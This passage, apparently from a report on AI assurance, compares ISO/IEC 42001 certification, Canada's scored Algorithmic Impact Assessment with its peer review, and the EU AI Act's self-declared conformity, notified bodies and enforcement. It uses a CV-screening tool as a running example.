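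Three of the standard's requirements matter most for assessment. The first is an impact assessment, in which the organisation must consider how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. It must record the results, use them when it assesses risks, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals and before significant changes. It decides which outsiders may see the results. A companion standard from May 2025, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, whom to involve and what to record. Organisations cannot be certified against it because it contains recommendations, not requirements.

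The standard requires the organisation to audit its management system at planned intervals, using auditors who can be objective and impartial. They check whether the system meets the standard and whether staff follow the system. The results go to the relevant managers, but the standard does not require a report to the board. A certified company may therefore have internal audits but no third line as defined in the three lines model.

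Finally, top management must review the system regularly. Managers consider audit results, faults and the steps taken to correct them, and changes in the organisation's circumstances, then decide what to improve. This prevents senior managers from leaving the whole subject to a compliance officer, but it also means that the people who run the business judge the system.

### How certification works

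A certification body audits in two stages, under rules that apply to all management systems. In stage 1, its auditors read the organisation's documents and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine a sample of records to check whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation must correct any serious failure before it gets a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year and a fuller one before renewal.

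The organisation chooses and pays the certification body, which creates the conflict of interest described in the first section. The general rules partly reduce this conflict. A certification body may not sell advice on management systems, and it must wait at least two years before certifying an organisation whose internal audits it has carried out. It can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but it cannot take a product off the market.

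These rules did not ensure that the auditors knew anything about AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Their audit teams need to understand AI technology, how organisations develop and use it, and how to judge an assessment of its risks and impacts. The standard also covers how much time an audit needs, which makes it harder for a certifier to win customers by offering cheap, hurried audits. An accreditation body can check a certifier against these requirements. This accreditation is separate from the approval of AI auditors that some US states have begun to introduce.

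Several well-known developers hold certificates. In January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, Anthropic (2025) announced one from Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Microsoft has a certificate from Mastermind for Azure AI Foundry Models, a catalogue of models offered through its cloud service, and for Security Copilot, an assistant for cybersecurity staff. It directs customers to a website where they can view the certificate and report. Salesforce has one for its Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI products. Deployers can hold certificates too. Clayton Utz, an Australian law firm, has one for its use of AI, according to So (2026), in *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first*.

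Readers of these announcements need to check the scope, the part of the organisation's work that the auditors examined. Microsoft's catalogue, for example, includes models from other companies. A certificate for how Microsoft manages the catalogue does not cover how those companies built their models.

### Certified processes and safe systems

Even within its scope, a certificate is not evidence that a particular system is safe or fair. Suprema, a South Korean company, makes biometric door-entry systems. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* that the certifier examined the company's policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight. The standard does not assess how well a product performs. A building manager therefore learns that Suprema has procedures for managing the AI in its devices, but not how often a device fails to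 recognise an employee, or whether it fails more often for women than for men.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a maximum error rate or require a particular definition of fairness. The two CV-tool developers in the previous section, who chose opposite definitions, could both have their management systems certified if each had assessed the impacts, recorded its choice and followed its own procedures. The certificate improves on a completed ALTAI questionnaire in one respect, because an outsider has checked that the procedures exist and that staff use them.

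Certificate holders reply that good processes make systems safe. Anthropic calls its certificate "independent validation" that it has a comprehensive framework for finding, assessing and reducing risks, including tests of whether systems behave as intended. Experience in other industries supports this view. Raji and colleagues write that US law requires makers of medical devices to document each stage of design, and they credit such controls with large improvements in safety. A management system also remains in place when a developer replaces a model, unlike a test result, which applies only to the version tested.

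Brundage and colleagues give another reason for auditors to examine the organisation as well as its models and systems. Risk arises from how AI systems, computing hardware and company decisions interact, and a model can cause harm inside the company before its release. Testing one model would miss much of this. They also want auditors to see enough non-public information to check the company's claims.

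The case for certifying processes is weaker when nobody also tests the product. Medical devices and aircraft are subject to regulation as well as process audits, and Raji and colleagues describe internal audit in such industries as one check among several. Controls can also fail even when the written procedures look sound. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known software weaknesses unrepaired. Attackers used those weaknesses in a huge data breach in 2017.

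In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that a finding apply to a defined service, including its version, users and permitted uses, and never to a developer or brand in general. They note that the same model could screen job applicants or draft emails, and that independent evaluation may be needed only for the first use. A certificate for the developer's management system would be the same in both cases.

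The certificate is still useful to an employer that wants to buy a CV-screening tool. If the tool is within the certificate's scope, the developer must have an impact assessment and internal audit results. The employer can ask to read these and, separately, ask how the tool performed for applicants like its own. The EU AI Act separately requires developers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, whether or not they hold this certificate.

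## Canada's scored questionnaire for government departments

Before a Canadian government department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The resulting score puts the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines whether an expert must review the system, whether a human must make the final decision, and how senior the person who approves it must be. By contrast, an organisation that has completed ALTAI or obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still decides for itself how much human oversight a particular system needs.

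The duty comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect on 1 April 2019. The Directive is a binding policy, not an act of parliament, issued by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government spending and management. The Board's staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, write the questions and set the scoring. The department, as the deployer, answers the questions and pays for the work. The AIA is therefore a self-assessment, but the department cannot choose the criteria or ignore the result. The EU AI Act similarly requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

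### Which systems the Directive covers

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 institutions must comply with the Directive. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that created it. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, but the Department of National Defence is not. The Directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones they have significantly modified since. Using a system on a different group of people counts as a modification, but routine maintenance doesn't.

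The system must also contribute to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a benefit, admitting a traveller or appointing a civil servant. The system doesn't have to make the decision itself. Software that summarises an application for the officer who decides is covered, and a department cannot avoid the Directive by having an officer sign off on whatever the software recommends. A program that applies rules written by people and contains no AI is also covered. The guide gives résumé screening as an example, so a department that used the CV-screening tool from the earlier sections to choose candidates for interview would need an AIA.

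The Directive applies to pilots that affect even a few real people, but not to spam filters, chatbots that direct people to government websites, or experiments on sample data. National security systems are exempt, although the guide recommends that departments follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. A department can also ask a government review board for an exception if it explains why it cannot comply.

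### When departments do the assessment, and who approves it

Departments complete the questionnaire twice, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. They complete it at the start of the design phase to find out which safeguards the project will need, and again before the system goes into use to check that the answers match what they built. They must publish the second version on the Open Government Portal in English and French. After that, they review it on a schedule they set themselves, and must also update it when the system's functions or scope change.

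The Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise. Departments have to involve lawyers from the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything, and privacy officials should review the AIA before publication.

The Assistant Deputy Minister who runs the programme, or another senior official named by the head of the department, is responsible for all this. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, that official had to complete and release the AIA but did not formally have to approve it. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding approval, and the current guidance includes it. Approval makes a named person accountable for the answers, but it adds little independence because that person's own programme would use the system.

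The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the resulting amendment to 24 June 2025. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American guidance on AI risk to Canadian rules.

### How the score works

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures the department takes to reduce the risk. Each answer has a point value.

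| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The answers on risk add up to the raw impact score, and the answers on mitigation add up to a separate score. The tool takes 15% off the raw impact score only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw impact score, gives the impact level: level I up to 25%, level II from 26% to 50%, level III from 51% to 75%, and level IV from 76%.

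Suppose a department wants to use the CV-screening tool and its answers on risk come to 93 points out of 169. That is 55%, which puts the tool at level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80% threshold, the raw score falls by 15% to 79.05 points, or about 47%, and the tool drops to level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at level III.

In general, the reduction moves a project from level III to level II if its raw score is between 51% and about 60%, and from level IV to level III if it is between 76% and about 89%. It never moves a project more than one level. This limits how far a department can lower the rating of a dangerous system, while still rewarding it for consulting people and testing its data. But the reduction is all or nothing. A department with 40 mitigation points would not improve its score by earning ten more, while one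 with 61 has a strong reason to look for one more favourable answer.

Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about impact, which cover rights, health, income and whether anyone can reverse the decision. Severe consequences for people do not by themselves produce a high level. A project with the maximum score for both decision and impact, and zero for everything else, would get 60 out of 169 points, or 36%, which is level II. This is a hypothetical case, since no real project would score zero in every other area.

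If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But for questions about risk, it means that a department that knows little about its system can get a lower impact level than one that has investigated its system thoroughly.

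This is most likely to matter when the department has bought the system, since a deployer often knows little about how the developer built it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that outside vendors had developed 38% of the 409 systems on the federal government's public AI register. The Directive requires the government to keep the right to access and test a vendor's software, and to let outsiders audit it, when an audit, investigation or court case makes this necessary. That helps an investigator later, but the team filling in the AIA may still lack the answers.

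### What changes with the level

The table compares the 2023 Directive with the draft revision in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which preceded the June 2025 amendment. Both versions have the same rules for the number of reviewers, when a human must make the final decision, and who approves systems at levels III and IV. The draft is stricter about notice and approval at the lower levels.

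| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System can decide without direct human involvement | Same as level I | A human must make the final decision | Same as level III |
| Notice to the people affected | 2023: none. Draft: plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published information about the system | Same as level III |
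| Approval to operate | 2023: none. Draft: Assistant Deputy Minister | Same as level I | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The CV-screening tool needs the same peer review at levels II and III, but the other requirements differ. At level III, a recruiter must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. At level II, the tool could reject applicants without a recruiter reading their CVs, and under the draft an Assistant Deputy Minister could approve it. A department that wants to save its recruiters' time would therefore benefit considerably from earning that 62nd mitigation point.

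The department awards itself points through its answers to the mitigation questions, which ask, for example, whether it has checked that its data are representative, keeps an audit trail, and gives people a way to challenge a decision. One question drafted for the 2025 revision asked "Will you undertake / Have you undertaken bias mitigations", so a first AIA can record a plan. In the second AIA, the department should replace plans with what it has actually done, and it should have documents ready in case somebody asks for them. Even so, as with ALTAI, a truthful yes shows that the department took a measure but not how well the measure worked.

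A human decision-maker is also a weaker safeguard than the table suggests. Das and colleagues argue that officers can feel pushed to accept software's recommendations, particularly if their managers judge them on speed. The register rarely explains how departments train officers to recognise the software's mistakes. The researchers read register entries but did not watch officers at work, so the pressure they describe is plausible but unmeasured. The Directive does require training, and the draft revision would have required departments to record each time a person overrules the system, which could show whether officers ever disagree with it.

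At level I, nobody outside the project has to check the answers. One assessment published in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers employment insurance software that, according to Das and colleagues, identifies cases in which recalculating a person's benefit would make no difference. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the department gave the software a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The software got no reduction for mitigation, but 30 points already put it at level I, where the rules then in force required no peer review or notice. Level I may well be right, since officers still recalculate the benefit if the person asks about the file. But the low score came from the department's own answers, and it meant that no expert had to check them.

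Anyone can at least read those answers. The published document is 20 pages long and describes what the software does. The public learns less from a company that completes ALTAI and doesn't publish the result.

### Peer review

A department must find experts to review any system at level II or above before using it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) allows experts from any level of government, university staff, researchers from civil society organisations, outside contractors, and members of an advisory board that the Secretariat specifies. At level IV, the federal experts must come from specialist bodies such as Statistics Canada or the National Research Council. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience and a security clearance. Few people know both the technical and the ethical side, so the guide strongly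 recommends using several reviewers at every level.

The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers should start once the AIA and the privacy and security assessments are finished or under way, early enough for the department to fix any problems they find.

The reviewers first compare the department's AIA answers with its documents and confirm the impact level. If the answers look wrong, the reviewers should wait until the department has dealt with the discrepancies before continuing. This check is the best protection against inflated mitigation scores. A reviewer of the CV-screening tool could ask to see the bias test behind one of the department's answers, and if no test existed, the tool might lose its score reduction and return to level III. The reviewers then look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the choice of model, and whether the department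 is ready to meet the Directive's other requirements. They do not have to repeat the department's tests, and they get access to the model only "where possible".

The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment, earlier work on the project and personal or institutional ties as possible conflicts of interest. It advises departments to look outside their own staff, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. This is advice, so a department could still appoint one of its own employees from another branch. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence, that employee would be on the second of the four steps at best, and a paid outsider on the third.

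Before the system goes into use, the department must publish either the full review or a plain-language summary, which it writes itself in consultation with the reviewer. The 2023 Directive also let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of using expert reviewers, but the 2024 draft removed that option.

Reviewers cannot block a system. The department may reject their recommendations if it gives a reason, and it only has to consider publishing its response. At level III or IV, the head of the department or the Treasury Board could refuse approval after reading a bad review. At level II, officials much closer to the programme requesting the system make the decision.

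### How well departments comply

Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, published in the Directive's early days, cites the *Globe and Mail* newspaper's finding that departments had submitted only one AIA, which came from the Treasury Board itself.

The government's AI register, which covered 42 institutions when it was released in November 2025, gives some idea of how many systems are in use. Das and colleagues found that 39% of the 409 systems, or about 160, were in production and another 44% were in development.

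Not all of these systems need an AIA. Many, such as tools for legal research or transcription, don't contribute to decisions about anyone's rights. Others, such as the Canada Revenue Agency's software for detecting fraudulent transactions, belong to exempt institutions.

But the register may also understate how many systems need an AIA. The government compiled it from existing sources, including the AIAs themselves, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, so a system that none of these mentioned would be missing. The Directive also covers software that contains no AI, which wouldn't belong on an AI register. Das and colleagues classed 86% of the systems as internal, but an internal tool can still need an AIA. For example, one system on the register highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers,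 and the scope guide gives this kind of summary as an example of what the Directive covers.

Das and colleagues doubt that publication alone makes a department accountable. About a quarter of the register's entries omit what data the system uses, and many include no risks or limitations. They warn of "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can find out that a system exists but not how to challenge it. Their evidence is about the register, and a full AIA contains much more, including a section on how people can challenge a decision. But people can use that information only if the department has published the AIA.

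Published AIAs are also hard to compare because the questionnaire keeps changing. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, its requirements and scoring have changed, and the Secretariat's team calls the AIA a work in progress. The Secretariat offers help with the questions and oversees compliance, but the Directive does not require it to check each department's scoring.

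An earlier review by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat found "critical gaps" that limited how well the Directive supported transparency, accountability and fairness. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which gives the views of its policy staff and not the government's official position, covered peer review and the timing of the AIA's release. Amendments followed in April 2023, adding measures on bias testing, explanations and peer review.

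The fourth review turned to enforcement, with a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. This suggests that the Secretariat could not previously be sure which departments were following the rules. The review proposed that the responsible Assistant Deputy Minister approve a summary of how each system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before the system goes into use. The Secretariat would then publish an overview every year. This would make a missing AIA easier to notice, although departments would still be reporting on themselves.

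The 2023 Directive let the Treasury Board respond to non-compliance with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The 2024 draft dropped that passage only because a broader government policy already covered it, so the Board still has this power. But it can act only if it finds out that a department skipped its AIA or got the answers wrong, and for a level I system it depends almost entirely on the department to tell it.

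## The EU AI Act: developers declare their own conformity

The EU AI Act requires a company that develops AI for certain sensitive uses to check its own system against legal requirements before selling it. Once the company signs a statement that the system complies, it can sell the system anywhere in the EU. In most cases no outsider has to review the system first, but an authority can inspect it later and fine the company if the system doesn't comply. Unlike Canada's Directive, which applies only to the government departments that use a system, the Act also applies to private companies and puts most of the work on the developer.

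The Act is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Parliament and Council postponed them in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The developer of a CV-screening tool, for example, now has until 2 December 2027 to comply. Nobody can yet say how well such companies will carry out the steps described below.

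### Deciding whether the system is high-risk

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so the developer first has to classify its own system. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside check under EU product law. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the CV-screening tool.

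The developer of a listed system may still conclude that its system is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page in its online guide to the Act, sets out this exemption. It is for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it applies if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format.
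- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. It might flag a recruiter who has suddenly become stricter.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating CVs.

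Developers can never claim the exemption for a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including their performance at work. A tool that scores applicants on how well they would do a job fits this definition, so it is high-risk. A tool that only marks the CVs that mention a driving licence is harder to classify. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft open for comment until 23 July.

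A developer that decides its system is not high-risk avoids almost all of the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. It only has to write down its assessment before the sale, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in a public EU database. The 2024 text required the database entry to include a short summary of the developer's grounds and a list of the countries where the system was available. The Omnibus deleted both items to reduce paperwork. The public can still see which of the four conditions the developer relied on, but not why it thinks the system meets that condition.

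An authority that doubts the classification can evaluate the system and order the developer to comply with the high-risk rules. If the developer misclassified the system to avoid those rules, the authority can also impose a fine.

### Preparing the evidence

A developer that accepts its CV tool is high-risk needs a quality management system: written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. The Act lists 13 elements, including data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help but doesn't prove compliance. The 2024 Act let the smallest companies meet some of the elements in a simpler way, and the Omnibus extends this to small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked companies.

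The tool must meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer must examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also choose measures and thresholds that suit the tool's purpose, then test the tool against them. The Act sets no threshold and no definition of fairness, so two developers with opposite definitions could both declare conformity. Either could still face a claim under discrimination law.

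Testing for bias may require data that companies normally cannot use, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, so an employer could check how the tool treats its own applicants but is not required to.

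If the tool runs on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. This could help a developer that knows little about the model.

An employer can also become the developer under the Act. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the developer's duties. The company that made the chatbot must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores this restriction has to assess the system without that help.

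The developer collects its evidence in the technical documentation. This describes the tool's purpose, design, training data, tests, human oversight and monitoring plan, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The developer must keep it for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, can use a simplified form. An authority will learn far more from this documentation than from a completed ALTAI questionnaire, but the developer doesn't have to publish the documentation.

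### The self-check and the declaration

The developer then carries out the conformity assessment. DATUREX's *Annex VI*, a copy of the legal text on a data protection firm's website, lists three parts to this assessment. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies. It also verifies that its design and development process and its plans for monitoring the tool in use match the documentation.

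Annex VI does not require the people who check the file to be separate from those who built the tool. A company could give the work to its internal audit department, if it has one, or let the product team check its own file. Neither needs to run new tests if the file already contains suitable ones.

Next, the developer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the tool meets the requirements and that the developer takes sole responsibility for the declaration. The developer must keep it for ten years and give authorities a copy if they ask.

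The developer also puts the CE mark on the tool, in digital form if it sells the tool as software. The same mark appears on toys and phone chargers, and buyers may mistake it for official approval. On a CV-screening tool, it means only that the developer has declared conformity. If a notified body took part in an assessment, its identification number appears next to the mark.

Before the sale, the developer registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a brief description of its data and logic, the declaration, and the instructions for use. The instructions must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. A job applicant who looked up the tool might find these figures, but not the test reports behind them.

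The developer's duties continue after the sale. It must collect and analyse information about how the tool performs throughout its life, including information from employers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on this monitoring, with a template for the monitoring plan. The developer must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Breaches of EU law on fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so illegal discrimination caused by the tool could be one.

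A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If the tool continues to learn while in use, changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

### When a notified body must assess the system

The European Commission's *Article 43* explains when a developer can assess its own system and when it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out third-party assessments. The table combines these rules with the changes in the Omnibus.

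| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Any listed use except biometrics, including hiring | The developer, under Annex VI |
| Biometrics, if the developer has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, under Annex VII |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, if Annex VII applies | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
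| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices that already need a third-party check | Whoever assesses the product, normally a notified body, with the AI requirements added |

"Biometrics" here means identifying people at a distance, sorting them into categories by physical features, or recognising their emotions. The developer of a CV tool cannot choose assessment by a notified body under Annex VII to reassure its customers. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI that notified bodies may assess, and biometrics is the only use listed apart from AI in regulated products. The developer of a CV tool can still hire a private auditor, but the audit would not replace its own assessment.

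Annex VII is much more demanding than Annex VI. The notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can inspect the data used to train and test the system. If the developer's tests are not good enough, the body can require more or run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model. A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, during which the body periodically audits the quality management system. The body can also refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate.

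For AI in other products, the quality of the check until recently depended on the product law. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped the procedures in all these laws and found that several do not include an audit of the developer's quality management system. A notified body could therefore approve a product without checking how the company handles changes in its AI. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have added this audit but removed the rules on examining the AI system's documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would merely reverse the problem. The final text requires both the audit and these checks of the AI system.

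The Omnibus did not close another gap they identified. Under the Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if product law requires a third party to check that product. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from such checks, including some whose failure could kill a patient, so the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to AI in the exempt devices.

Some manufacturers can also avoid a notified body where product law provides for one, because certain product laws let them assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, as long as they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

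### How independent notified bodies are

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets out the rules for notified bodies. A body must be independent of the developer, its competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, although the body can use such systems for its own operations. The body may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement, and it must have enough permanent staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data.

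Of the five parts of independence in the first section, these rules deal best with judgement, and Annex VII gives the notified body good access to evidence. They do less about selection and pay, because the developer pays the notified body and can normally choose any that is authorised for its kind of system. Publication is also limited, because the body must keep what it learns confidential. A notified body is on the third step of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, but it also has the enforceable access that belongs to the fourth.

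The Omnibus makes the AI Office, a part of the Commission, responsible for the third-party assessment of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office must delegate the work to a notified body, which then acts for the Commission, though the developer still pays. The Office can withdraw the work if the body does it badly.

It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated under the Act, but there were probably few in mid-2026, because lawmakers cited slow progress in setting up national conformity assessment systems as one reason for the Omnibus. For now, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them if somebody has checked their independence and their competence in AI. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

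### Harmonised standards and the delay

The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, are supposed to explain how to meet them. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities then treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise.

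One of these standards, prEN 18286, covers the quality management system that the Act requires. The standards bodies opened it for public comment in October 2025, but it is a draft and so gives no presumption of conformity. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the finished standard would cover the developer's procedures, not how well a tool performs. The Commission has also asked for standards on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

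The developer of a CV tool assesses its own system whether or not standards exist, though standards make the assessment easier to carry out and defend. Every developer of a high-risk biometric system needs a notified body as long as there are no standards or common specifications. Once they exist, a developer that applies them in full can assess its own system, so progress on standards may reduce the number of outside assessments.

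Late standards were a main reason for the postponement, along with late guidance and unprepared national authorities. The rules for Annex III uses, including hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The rules will apply on the new dates even if the standards are late again.

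The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. If a developer sells the first copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers without ever doing a conformity assessment. Most software changes too often for this exemption to last many years, but it gives developers a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. If the developer intends the tool for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

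### What the employer must do

The employer that uses the CV tool is a deployer and has lighter duties than the developer. It must follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. It must monitor the tool, keep the tool's automatic records for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must stop using the tool and tell the developer and the authorities.

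The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. An applicant who is significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This partly addresses the complaint about Canada's register, that people could find out about a system but not how to challenge it.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A ministry that used AI to screen CVs would need to do an assessment, but a supermarket would not, although a mistake by the tool could keep an applicant from getting a job at either.

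The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who could be affected and what harm they could suffer. It also describes how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, and deployers that are public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the assessment doesn't produce a score that triggers further safeguards, and the market surveillance authority doesn't have to approve it.

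The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law often requires anyway. The AI Office must also develop a template questionnaire, with an automated tool. These measures will save time, but they may encourage deployers to copy text about privacy instead of considering discrimination.

### Checks after the sale

Member states appoint market surveillance authorities to check systems that are already on sale. An authority can demand a developer's technical documentation and get full access to the data used to train and test the system. The authority can also see the source code if it needs the code to judge conformity and other checks have not been enough. If it finds that a system breaks the rules or is dangerous, it can order the developer to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

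Anyone who thinks someone has broken the rules can complain to the market surveillance authority. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also get documents about a system. The Omnibus requires them to request these from the authority, which must obtain them from the developer or deployer if necessary. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

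A developer that fails in its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extends this to small mid-caps. A small CV-tool developer with a turnover of €40 million could therefore pay at most €1.2 million. Giving an authority false information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The fundamental rights impact assessment is not among the duties that carry the 3% fine under the Act, so member states must set their own penalties for deployers that skip it.

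The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of some systems. These include most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If the company that makes a chatbot also sold a hiring tool based on the same model, the AI Office, not a national authority, would supervise the tool.

The AI Office can enter these companies' premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order explanations of their systems. It can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions when it finds a breach or makes a company's promises binding.

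All this gives the developer a better reason to be honest than a voluntary checklist does, provided the authority has the time and staff to check. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money is not guaranteed.

### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not need a conformity assessment. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and they can use a code of practice to show how they comply. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes the code as voluntary.

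The code, published in July 2025, goes further than the Act on outside assessment. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own tests. A company does not need external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go without them if it searched early enough, for example through a public call, and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

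The company still selects the evaluators and decides whether an exception applies, but it must explain these decisions to the AI Office. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish its view of whether such codes are adequate, but following one does not create a presumption of conformity.

### The argument over self-declaration

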